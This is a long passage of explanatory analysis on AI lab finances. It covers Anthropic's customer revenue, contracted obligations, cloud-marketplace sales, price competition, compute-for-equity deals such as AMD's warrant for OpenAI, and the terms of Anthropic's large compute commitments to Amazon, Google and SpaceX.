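Larger customers can negotiate. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to move businesses to multi-year contracts that can't be cancelled and set a minimum spend, in exchange for cheaper tokens. If a bank commits to spending $12 million a year and gets a 15% discount, it can buy tokens that would otherwise cost $14.1 million. But it owes the $12 million even if it uses fewer tokens, so it saves money only if it uses more than 85% of the tokens it has paid for.

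A customer may also regret such a contract if prices fall or another lab releases a better model. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to resist long contracts for similar reasons, and says some organisations have already pulled back because of usage costs.

### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic earned $13.1 billion from usage fees in the first half of 2026, about 80% of its revenue. Kahn attributes all of those fees to enterprise customers, which is probably close but not exact. Some of the fees may come from individual developers, and business spending on Team seats presumably counts as subscription revenue instead.

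In the year to 30 September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of roughly $230 each. More than 1,900 of the large customers paid over $1 million, and about 250 paid over $10 million, according to Rijo.

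Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or some $8.3 billion. The company depends on its biggest customers less than it did in 2025, when two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of revenue, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026), a Chinese account of a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus. In 2026 no customer has supplied more than 10%, and in the third quarter the top five's share was down to 21%.

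Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products, and they also supply its compute and own its shares (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its nine-month revenue, about $2 billion, came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. It would lose much of that money if it fully enforced its rules.

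Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even counting any who have since left. That growth is hard to reconcile with a widespread backlash against AI bills, which Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) raised in June. Some companies did cut back, but Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the following quarter.

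### How much revenue is under contract

Anthropic's customers could still reverse that growth quickly. Most usage contracts set a price per token but don't require the customer to buy any, so a company stops paying for an agent as soon as it turns the agent off. Kahn reports that many contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its own compute bill however little its customers buy.

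The best measure of what customers can't easily cancel is "remaining performance obligations", which stood at $10.8 billion at the end of June 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that this figure combines deferred revenue, which is mostly money customers have paid for services they haven't yet received, with future revenue from contracts they can't cancel.

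Suppose a bank signs a three-year contract with a minimum spend of $30 million and has used $12 million of tokens so far. The remaining $18 million counts towards total obligations. If the bank ends up spending $50 million in total, the extra $20 million becomes revenue when it uses the tokens, but never counts as an obligation. The measure therefore shows how much customers have already agreed to pay for, provided that they can pay, but is a poor guide to how much Anthropic will sell.

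Anthropic's $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue was slightly less than its revenue for the second quarter alone, and some of it may not arrive for years. By the end of September, the contracted total had risen 28% to $13.8 billion, while quarterly revenue had risen 47%. Anthropic was signing more customers to firm contracts, but its sales outside those contracts were growing faster.

### Selling through cloud companies

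Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through the online marketplaces of cloud companies, which rent out computing power and sell software. The share rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, and levelled off at 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) and the leaked draft.

A company that already rents servers from Amazon can switch on Claude in its Amazon account. It doesn't need to approve a new supplier, and the cost appears on its usual Amazon bill. Anthropic sets the price and has its own contract with the customer, but Amazon collects the money, keeps a fee and passes on the rest.

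The fee was about 16 cents per dollar of sales in 2025, or $351 million on $2.16 billion. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) credits that estimate to Reuters. There seems to be no public figure for 2026.

OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic inflates its revenue by billions of dollars by counting these sales in full. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* points out that US accounting rules allow a company to report such sales either in full or after subtracting the partner's cut. With a cut of 16 cents per dollar, the difference was $351 million in 2025. At the same rate, it would have been about $1.25 billion in the first half of 2026, so "billions" is plausible for this year, but the difference is still less than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue.

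Anthropic counts cloud providers' fees as a sales and marketing cost, so it doesn't subtract them when calculating its 85% margin. If the providers still kept 16 cents per dollar in the first half of 2026, subtracting their fees too would lower the margin to about 78%.

Selling through cloud companies gives Anthropic access to their huge sales forces, but it also means giving up some control. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60% of that, so a dispute with one of them could delay large payments. According to 金融界, Anthropic also warns that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms. They also sell competing models and can decide how hard to promote Claude.

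### Price competition

Anthropic has cut its prices sharply, but mostly for customers who don't need its best model. In August 2025 its best model, Opus 4.1, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Opus 5.5 is far more capable and costs about a quarter as much. Anthropic's strongest models are now in the Fable line, however, and Fable 5.1 costs only a third less than Opus 4.1 did.

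Some of the pressure comes from OpenAI, which Sacra says has cut its API prices aggressively. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many labs' models through one connection. The ranking shows a lot of demand for cheap tokens, but it is a poor guide to revenue because an Opus token brings in more money. OpenRouter's users are also unusual, since many choose the service because it makes switching easy.

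Open-weight models put pressure on prices in a different way. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can run the model. Several hosting companies can then sell access to the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. In autumn 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens for its open-weight model, while Anthropic charged $3 and $15 for Sonnet 4.5. Without caching, the bug fix above would have cost $1.34 on DeepSeek's model and $14.67 on Anthropic's, assuming both needed the same number of tokens. Sonnet has since become a third cheaper.

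Businesses that don't want to send data to China can still use Chinese models. The American hosting company Fireworks offers Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on servers in the United States and keeps none of the customer's data. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its own model, Composer 2.5, on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it can now serve some of its users without paying Anthropic or OpenAI for tokens.

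Many businesses still pay several times as much for a frontier model because a failure on difficult work costs more than the tokens. Suppose an agent costs $3 per task and succeeds 90% of the time, while a cheaper one costs 30 cents and succeeds 70% of the time. If each failure takes up $50 of an engineer's time, the expensive agent costs $8 per task on average and the cheap one $15.30. On easy work, where both nearly always succeed, the cheap agent costs less overall. Price competition should therefore affect simple, high-volume work first and reach harder tasks as cheap models improve.

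A company that uses a model through an API can switch to another model fairly easily. Its programmers change the connection, then test and adjust their instructions to the model. Switching is harder once employees rely on Claude Code or have built up instructions and connections around it. Anthropic itself has made switching somewhat easier by publishing the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data.

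Businesses also switch AI providers for reasons other than price. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, Claude for Legal. Labs that sell both models and finished applications risk losing customers this way, though Spellbook is only one example.

So far, growth in usage has outweighed the price cuts. Anthropic estimates that the cuts cost it $600 million between the second and third quarters, which implies that the same usage at the old prices would have raised revenue by 52% instead of 47%. The retention figure doesn't show how loyal customers are, because a company could spend nine times as much with Anthropic as before and still give most of its new work to a rival.

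### Charging for results

Under token pricing, the customer pays for failed attempts. If an agent costs $3 per attempt and fixes a bug half the time, each fixed bug costs $6 on average. A lab could instead charge $8 per fixed bug and nothing for failures. It would make more money if the agent improved and lose money if the work proved harder than expected. It would also no longer have an incentive to have its models use more tokens than they need.

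Software companies already charge for AI by the successful result. In 2025 Intercom charged 99 cents for each customer-service conversation that its AI agent resolved. This works for customer service because resolved conversations are easy to count and mostly alike. A lab and a customer would find it much harder to agree on when an agent had successfully completed a market analysis. Anthropic reports revenue only from usage fees and subscriptions, so any sales it makes by result are probably small.

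A more ambitious proposal is for labs to take a share of what customers gain. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that licensing, intellectual property agreements and outcome-based pricing would let the company share in the value AI creates in fields such as drug discovery.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens to search biological data and had helped to identify an enzyme system whose function is still unknown. Even if all of those tokens had been billed as Fable 5.1 output, they would have cost $10,500. A drug that came out of such a search could earn billions, but a lab paid by the token would get almost none of that money.

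A drug company would have little reason to agree to a royalty, however, if a rival AI lab charged by the token for an equally good model. The two sides would also have to decide how much of a discovery was due to the model and how much to the scientists and laboratories that tested its ideas. The AI lab might then wait a decade for a drug to reach the market. Anthropic has not disclosed significant revenue from scientific research, according to Sacra.

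### Governments and spare compute

Labs have signed government contracts, but the best-known ones are small compared with their other sales. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $200 million would equal about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic also offered federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1, a price that makes sense only as a way to win paying customers later.

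Selling compute has already become a much larger business, at least for SpaceX. Its AI arm rents chips to Anthropic under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion. Zinner reports that Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was available, which it expected in December 2026. At that rate, SpaceX would receive $37 billion a year from Anthropic alone, about three quarters of OpenAI's run rate. But SpaceX may not receive the full $120.5 billion, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027.

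Reselling computing capacity is still mostly an idea for the stand-alone labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company was looking at ways to do it. Anthropic is unlikely to have much to spare while it pays high prices for extra capacity at short notice. It would have more to sell if demand for its models fell, but if demand fell across the industry, other labs would be trying to get rid of theirs at the same time.

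## How does a compute-for-equity deal work?

A compute-for-equity deal links the purchase or supply of compute to an ownership stake. In most of these deals, a supplier buys shares in a lab that is also its customer. Amazon, for example, had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. A lab can also get a stake in its supplier. The chipmaker AMD has agreed to give OpenAI shares in AMD, almost for free, if OpenAI buys enough AMD chips.

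The table sorts the deals by what each side hands over. A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a set price, so it is valuable if the shares sell for much more than that.

| Arrangement | Supplier gives | Customer gives | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash investment | Cash and compute | Shares, and payment for the compute | Amazon and Anthropic |
| Cloud credits | Compute instead of cash | Shares | Microsoft and OpenAI in their early years |
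| Warrant for the customer | Chips, and a right to buy the supplier's shares | Payment for the chips | AMD and OpenAI |
| Warrant for the supplier | Compute, credit or a guarantee | A right to buy the customer's shares | Nvidia and smaller cloud companies |

### Suppliers that buy shares in labs

Suppose a cloud company pays $1 billion for new shares in a lab, and the lab agrees to buy $3 billion of compute from it over three years. The investment covers the first year's bill, and the lab has to get the other $2 billion from its customers or other investors. If the compute costs the cloud company $2 billion to provide, it makes $1 billion in profit on the sales, so it would break even if the shares became worthless. But if the lab fails after one year, the cloud company loses about two thirds of its investment and is left with the capacity it built for the other two years.

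Amazon's deal with Anthropic works in much the same way. Amazon invested $8 billion through convertible notes from 2023 to 2025, according to EconoTimes. In the second quarter of 2026 it bought $10 billion of preferred shares, whose owners usually get paid before ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or closed. Another $15 billion is available under a financing agreement. Zinner explains that this money becomes available in steps of $5 billion as compute capacity under the companies' commercial agreements reaches set milestones, which is about when Anthropic's bills rise. Even if Anthropic draws all of it, Amazon will have put in $33 billion, or 30% of the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon.

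Amazon's investment in Anthropic has been very profitable so far. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, about thirteen times what it paid and more than twice Anthropic's spending commitment. The notes accounted for $146.2 billion of that, at about $79 a share, which implies roughly 1.84 billion shares. Zinner puts the loans behind the notes at $6.2 billion, so Amazon paid about $3.40 a share, compared with the listing price of $83.

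Amazon still holds these notes instead of the shares because its ownership of Anthropic is capped at 12%, but it also gains from a rising share price through the notes. They pay no interest, and when they fall due Amazon can ask for its $6.2 billion back. It would have no reason to do that at anything like the present share price. If Anthropic's shares collapsed, however, Amazon could recover the loan by keeping money it owed Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements, while most other creditors would have to wait for Anthropic to pay them.

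Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares under an agreement from March 2026. Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more until December 2030 and had drawn none of it by the end of June. Whether it can get this money depends on conditions in certain compute agreements with other companies and on its revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic told investors that it had always exceeded the revenue targets. If it missed one, Google could defer the money tied to those targets, so part of the financing could be delayed when low revenue made Anthropic need it most.

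Google also received an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price, which would be about 120 million shares at $83 each. Using the whole option would reduce the $20 billion by as much as half, so it wouldn't simply add to the money available. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, even if it doesn't use the capacity.

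Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, can benefit from a lab's spending without selling to the lab directly. In November 2025, Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of compute from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Nvidia later told its shareholders that Anthropic was expanding its use of Azure on Nvidia systems. Nvidia pays Anthropic for shares, Anthropic pays Microsoft for compute, and Microsoft pays Nvidia for chips. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft has since grown to $44.9 billion through May 2033, according to the autumn 2026 filings.

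### What became of Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI

Nvidia's best-known deal with a lab never took effect in its original form. On 22 September 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would deploy at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Large orders for AI chips are often measured by the electricity the equipment draws, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia planned to invest "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed", or an average of up to $10 billion per gigawatt.

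Under that plan, Nvidia would have invested only after each gigawatt was built, so OpenAI would have needed other money to build it. A letter of intent usually doesn't bind either side. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in December, more than two months after the letter, that the companies still hadn't signed a contract (Fortune, 2025). In early February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the $100 billion "never a commitment" and said Nvidia would consider each funding round separately (Fortune, 2026).

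Later that month the companies replaced the plan with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, as eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) confirmed the investment on 27 February and announced that OpenAI would use three gigawatts of dedicated Nvidia capacity for inference and two for training.

Reports differ on how closely Nvidia's investment depends on OpenAI deploying its chips. *Nvidia Pivots To $30 Billion Direct Stake In OpenAI* (Mishra, 2026) describes the new stake as separate from the old deployment milestones, while Tom's Hardware describes the five gigawatts as part of the investment's terms. Both can be right if the deal commits OpenAI to using the capacity but doesn't require it to finish installation before Nvidia pays. Nvidia's investment would then come to $6 billion per gigawatt, compared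 with $10 billion in the original plan.

Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion in the same funding round, but only $15 billion was due at first. The other $35 billion depended on conditions that the companies didn't name. An announced total can include money that the lab may never receive, and Nvidia's abandoned plan is a reason not to count any of the total until an agreement is signed.

In August 2026 Nvidia also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a data-centre site in Ohio, according to the copy of Nvidia's quarterly report at opencapital.sh. In exchange, the site will use only Nvidia hardware, with limited exceptions. The guarantees start as OpenAI's leases begin, and Nvidia expects the first phase of construction to finish in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in January 2028. With the guarantees and the $30 billion of shares, Nvidia could eventually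 have more at risk in OpenAI than under the abandoned plan, although it pays nothing on the guarantees unless OpenAI defaults.

### Investment in cloud credits

A cloud company can also pay for shares with compute. It gives the lab credits, which the lab spends on that company's cloud as if they were money. The best-known case is Microsoft's early funding of OpenAI, which started with $1 billion and was followed by a reported $10 billion from 2023. According to press reports in late 2023, much of the later investment was computing rather than cash.

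Credits cost the supplier less than their face value. Suppose a cloud company gives a lab $1 billion of credits for $1 billion of shares. If providing the computing costs the company $600 million, it has bought the shares at a 40% discount. The real cost is lower if the chips would otherwise have stood idle, but it rises to the full $1 billion in lost sales if another customer would have rented them at full price.

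Credits give the lab less freedom than cash, because it can't use them to pay salaries or rent cheaper chips elsewhere. The lab may also overpay, because credits normally buy computing at the cloud company's own prices. If the lab could have negotiated 20% off as a large customer, it has given up $1 billion of shares for computing it could have bought for $800 million. Still, a lab that would have spent the money on the same cloud loses little by taking credits if the price is fair.

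AI labs could make the same kind of trade with their own customers, by taking shares in a start-up in return for tokens. This would be a cheap way to invest, because at Anthropic's 85% margin, $1 million of tokens costs a lab about $150,000 to serve. The investment would cost the lab more than that only if it was short of compute or if the start-up would otherwise have paid cash.

### AMD's warrant for OpenAI

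AMD is Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, or GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Its agreement with OpenAI gives the buyer of the chips a stake in the company that makes them, the reverse of the usual arrangement. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out the terms. OpenAI received a warrant in October 2025 to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, or $1.6 million in total. Instead of paying in cash, it can give up some of the shares, which at $600 a share would be fewer than 3,000.

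OpenAI doesn't get these shares simply by signing the agreement. They vest, meaning that OpenAI earns the right to them, in blocks known as tranches. Each depends on several conditions:

- **Purchases.** The first tranche vests after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 chips. The full 160 million shares vest only if OpenAI, or companies buying on its behalf, purchase six gigawatts.
- **Share price.** AMD's shares also have to reach a series of rising targets. The $600 target applies only to the last tranche.
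- **Use of the chips.** After a tranche vests, OpenAI has to meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can buy the shares. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors that these conditions are meant to make OpenAI's use of the chips a success, according to Futuriom's *AMD Expands Market With OpenAI Deal* (2025).

The warrant expires in October 2030, and OpenAI loses the right to any shares it hasn't earned by then. So far, it is bound to buy only the first gigawatt. The other five are optional, but the warrant gives OpenAI a reason to buy them. In the warrant, AMD calls the shares an "incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases".

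At $600 each, 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each of the six gigawatts. OpenAI could sell the shares and use the money to pay for chips, so the warrant works as a discount.

The size of the discount depends on AMD's share price. The example below assumes that OpenAI pays $20 billion for each gigawatt of chips and receives the same number of shares, about 26.7 million, for each one. Both assumptions are invented. The last column shows what OpenAI pays for one gigawatt after selling the shares it received for it.

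| AMD share price at sale | OpenAI pays AMD | Value of shares | Net cost to OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | $20 billion | $5.3 billion | $14.7 billion |
| $400 | $20 billion | $10.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| $600 | $20 billion | $16.0 billion | $4.0 billion |

AMD receives the same $20 billion in every row. Its shareholders pay for the discount, because AMD creates new shares and sells them for almost nothing. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, AMD had 1.62 billion shares worth $267 billion, or about $165 each, when it announced the deal. If OpenAI earned all 160 million new shares, the total would rise to 1.78 billion, and an investor who had owned 1% of AMD would own about 0.91%.

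At $600 a share, the company would be worth $1.07 trillion, counting the new shares. If it had the same value but only its original 1.62 billion shares, each would be worth about $659. The original shareholders would have given up $59 a share, or $96 billion in total. But their shares would also have risen from $165 to $600, so most would have little reason to object.

Whether AMD's shareholders got a good deal depends on what OpenAI would have done without the warrant, which nobody can observe. If OpenAI would have bought six gigawatts anyway, AMD gave away 9% of the company for nothing. If the warrant persuaded OpenAI to buy the chips and helped AMD win other customers, the shareholders may have kept 91% of a much more valuable company. The share-price targets protect shareholders from giving away the later tranches if the deal fails to lift the price, though a general rise in technology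 shares could also meet the targets.

OpenAI could get less than $96 billion if it stops after one gigawatt or sells early tranches at lower prices, or if AMD's shares never reach $600. It could get more if it keeps its shares until they are worth more than $600. If AMD's chips disappoint, AMD's share price will probably fall, which would shrink the discount when OpenAI would most want it.

AMD has since made a very similar arrangement with Meta. Boardroom Alpha lists the same maximum of 160 million shares, six gigawatts and final share-price target of $600. If both customers earned all their shares, AMD would issue 320 million new shares, and its original shareholders would own about 84% of the company.

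Anthropic appears to have received a smaller stake of this kind from a company that leases it computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors found a $1.128 billion warrant connected with the company, but the name of the issuer, whose shares the warrant's holder can buy, is missing from the public record. Anthropic would have had no reason to leave out its own name, so the leasing company probably issued the warrant to Anthropic as an incentive to sign the lease.

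### Customers that give suppliers a stake

A customer can also offer its own shares to get better terms. Suppose a young cloud company wants to lease a data centre, but the landlord doubts that it can pay the rent for seven years. A chipmaker promises to pay if the cloud company defaults. In return, the cloud company gives the chipmaker a warrant to buy its shares. The cloud company gets the building without paying the chipmaker a cash fee, and the chipmaker gets a customer with room to install its chips.

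Nvidia has made deals like this. In its report for the quarter ending in April 2026, it disclosed that it had guaranteed partners' leases in exchange for warrants. Its maximum exposure was $3.5 billion, and the partners had set aside $712 million to cover part of it. In its next report, Nvidia described these partners as AI clouds, companies that buy its chips and rent them out. It also received warrants in other public companies that quarter, which it valued at $824 million in July.

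None of those partners is a frontier lab, but labs could pay suppliers this way too. A warrant costs a lab nothing at the start and could be worth a lot to the supplier later. It suits a lab that expects a higher share price than its supplier does, or one that has no cash to spare.

Anthropic has instead used debt to put off some of its bills. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic in place of rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the notes can't be used to raise cash. They normally carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Interest is added to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic used a 9% note to cover $1 billion of rent and repaid it after three years, it would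 owe about $1.31 billion, or $1.47 billion at 13%.

This is vendor financing, credit from a supplier that helps a customer buy the supplier's goods. Amazon's notes are interest-free, but they have already cost Anthropic's other shareholders far more than the 9% a year charged here, because Amazon's right to 1.84 billion shares has become so valuable.

### Why both sides agree

Labs made their early deals because they were short of cash, and an investment from a supplier let them pay for compute before they had many customers. This explains Anthropic's first agreements with Google and Amazon better than its recent ones. By autumn 2026, Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in Anthropic's accounts. The company still had reason to arrange more funding because it had promised to spend several times that amount on compute.

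A lab may also hope to get chips sooner when they are scarce. A supplier that owns part of a lab has some reason to keep it well supplied, because a lab without chips loses customers and its shares lose value. In the 2025 letter of intent, OpenAI named Nvidia a "preferred" partner, and the two companies planned to design their future hardware and software to work together.

However, there is only weak evidence that suppliers give priority to labs they own shares in. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all had stakes in Anthropic when it was renting expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. They may have given Anthropic all the compute they could, and it might have had to rent even more without them. But several of them also own shares in OpenAI, and a supplier with stakes in both labs gains little by taking chips from one to give to the other. Amazon, for example, plans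 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, more than the $33 billion it has invested in or set aside for Anthropic.

Suppliers get customers who have promised to buy before the capacity exists, which makes it less risky to order chips or build a data centre. For AMD, a large order from OpenAI could also help persuade other customers that its chips could replace Nvidia's. Analysts expected AMD's sales to be about $33 billion in 2025, and the first gigawatt alone could add a large fraction of that.

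Ownership also gives a supplier some of the profit if the lab grows faster than its spending on compute. A cloud company that only rented chips to Anthropic would earn its usual margin whether Anthropic was worth $60 billion or $1 trillion. Amazon's gain on its Anthropic shares and notes is about $220 billion. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon over ten years are half that, and Amazon has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of them.

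Nvidia is now making such investments on a large scale. In the six months to July 2026, new investments added a net $31.0 billion to its holdings in private companies, compared with $0.9 billion a year earlier. It had committed another $25 billion, subject to conditions, to AI labs, companies that finance infrastructure, and other private firms. Some of this money returns to Nvidia when the companies or their cloud providers buy its chips, which makes it harder to tell how much demand would exist without its investments.

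### What the lab gives up

When a lab sells new shares, it dilutes its existing owners, meaning that they own a smaller percentage of the company. OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If all of that money arrived on those terms, the new investors would own 13% of a company worth $840 billion. An employee who had owned 1% would own 0.87%, but those shares would still be worth $7.3 billion because the company would have $110 billion more in cash. Dilution hurts existing owners when the lab sells its shares too cheaply or wastes what it gets for them.

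In hindsight, Anthropic sold some of its shares very cheaply. The 1.84 billion shares behind Amazon's notes would have raised about $153 billion at the November listing price, compared with the $6.2 billion that Amazon lent. But nobody would have paid $83 a share in 2023, and Anthropic might have grown much more slowly without Amazon's money and chips. The other shareholders give up more of their future profits than of their voting power, since Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a separate class of non-voting shares held mainly by its business partners.

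A lab can also come to depend on one supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue still went to Microsoft in 2025, six years after Microsoft first invested. Cost of revenue is mostly what OpenAI spends on serving its users, so a dispute with Microsoft could have interrupted nearly everything OpenAI sold. OpenAI has since added agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon. Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's own chips as well as Nvidia's. Its engineers have to make the same models run well on three kinds of hardware, but the company can shift work between them if one supplier raises its prices or delivers late.

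The largest suppliers depend on the labs much less. Cape Fear Advisors found that the average yearly value of Anthropic's commitments to each supplier was equal to 4.1% of total revenue for Alphabet (Google's parent company), 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. The three contracts total at least $276 billion. Any of these suppliers could survive losing Anthropic's business far more easily than Anthropic could replace the capacity. Anthropic should have more influence when it negotiates with smaller companies such as Broadcom and SpaceX, where its commitments were equal to 39% and 63% of yearly revenue.

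A stake in the supplier can also weaken a lab's bargaining position. Suppose OpenAI has bought five gigawatts from AMD, and AMD's shares have reached $600. If the tranches are equal, the sixth gigawatt comes with shares worth $16 billion. To win that order, Nvidia would have to offer chips that were $16 billion cheaper or worth $16 billion more, so AMD has less need to cut its price. The effect disappears if AMD's shares are so far below the $600 target that OpenAI has given up on the last tranche.

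Outsiders can't easily tell how much a lab has paid for a supplier's investment. A supplier could pay $1.2 billion for shares worth $1 billion, then later recover the difference by charging $200 million more for compute. The lab would appear to have sold its shares for more than it really did. An investor would need the prices in both contracts to check for this. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out its chip prices and several of the prices at which its notes convert into shares, along with the revenue targets in Google's agreement and the capacity milestones in Amazon's.

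## What does a lab promise when it reserves compute?

A lab that reserves compute promises to pay for capacity that often doesn't exist yet. The contract sets how much capacity the supplier will provide and when, how long the lab will pay for it, what the lab owes if it uses less, and how either side can end the contract. Anthropic kept its chip prices private, but its filings give the size, length and exit terms of its largest compute contracts.

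### The parts of a compute contract

How many chips a gigawatt can run depends on the chip. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips from its first agreement with SpaceX, announced in May 2026. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt would run roughly 730,000. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so a gigawatt in 2030 should be worth more to a lab than a gigawatt today. Published figures for the same deal can also differ. Futurum Group gives five gigawatts for Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom, while inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives about 3.5.

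Reserved compute can take years to arrive. According to filings found by Cape Fear Advisors, the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed in July 2026 that it had leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky. TeraWulf expects to hand over the site between late 2027 and early 2028, and the lease then runs for 20 years. Anthropic leases chips for much less time, often five years, so a building may outlast several generations of them.

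Under a take-or-pay term, the lab owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. If a lab promises to spend at least $10 billion over five years but uses only $7 billion of compute, it pays the supplier the other $3 billion in a payment called a true-up. If the companies settle only at the end of the fifth year, the lab can make up for two slow years with three busy ones. If they settle every year, the lab pays for each slow year's shortfall and gets no credit for heavier use later.

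The supplier has obligations too. According to Sean, Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

Some contracts also depend on events that haven't happened yet. Anthropic's commitment falls by $34.9 billion if Lambda, a smaller cloud company, can't lease a building it needs. Nscale, another smaller cloud company, has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

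### Amazon, Google and SpaceX

Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and SpaceX have similar headline values, but they commit the company to very different things.

| | Amazon | Google | SpaceX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | At least $110.0 billion | At least $121.3 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Period | May 2026 to April 2036 | April 2026 to July 2033 | May 2026 into 2029 |
| Monthly cost | $0.9 billion on average | $1.4 billion on average | $3.1 billion at full delivery |
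| If Anthropic uses less | It pays the difference | It pays the difference | It still pays the monthly fee |

The Amazon and Google figures are minimums, and Anthropic may end up paying more. It can't leave the Amazon contract unless Amazon seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

The $120.5 billion SpaceX figure is a maximum, because either company can end either agreement with 90 days' notice after an initial period. That period ends in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. From then on, three months' notice at the full rate would cost Anthropic about $9.3 billion.

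The SpaceX deal has grown quickly. In June, SpaceX's prospectus listed a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 chips, or roughly $5.30 per chip per hour. The total was at most about $46 billion, and either side could give notice after three months. By October, the monthly price at full delivery was two and a half times as high, and the earliest date for giving notice had moved from about August to January.

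An exit clause can serve the supplier as well as the customer. Anthropic can drop the SpaceX chips if its sales fall, but SpaceX can also take them back when Anthropic's sales are strong and replacements are scarce. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term. SpaceX also told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models.

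### What the $895.4 billion contains

The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up 31% of the $895.4 billion of commitments that Anthropic reported on 2 November 2026. Another $125.2 billion is rent on five-year leases for Anthropic Direct, the company's programme for setting up dedicated data centres with outside partners, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

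This total differs from ordinary debt because Anthropic hasn't yet received most of the computing it has agreed to buy, whereas a borrower already has the money it must repay. If a supplier never delivers, Anthropic generally doesn't have to pay. US accounting rules reflect this difference by counting a long lease as a liability on the balance sheet only once the tenant gets the building or chips. Until then, the lease appears only in the notes to the accounts, as do most promises to buy cloud services.

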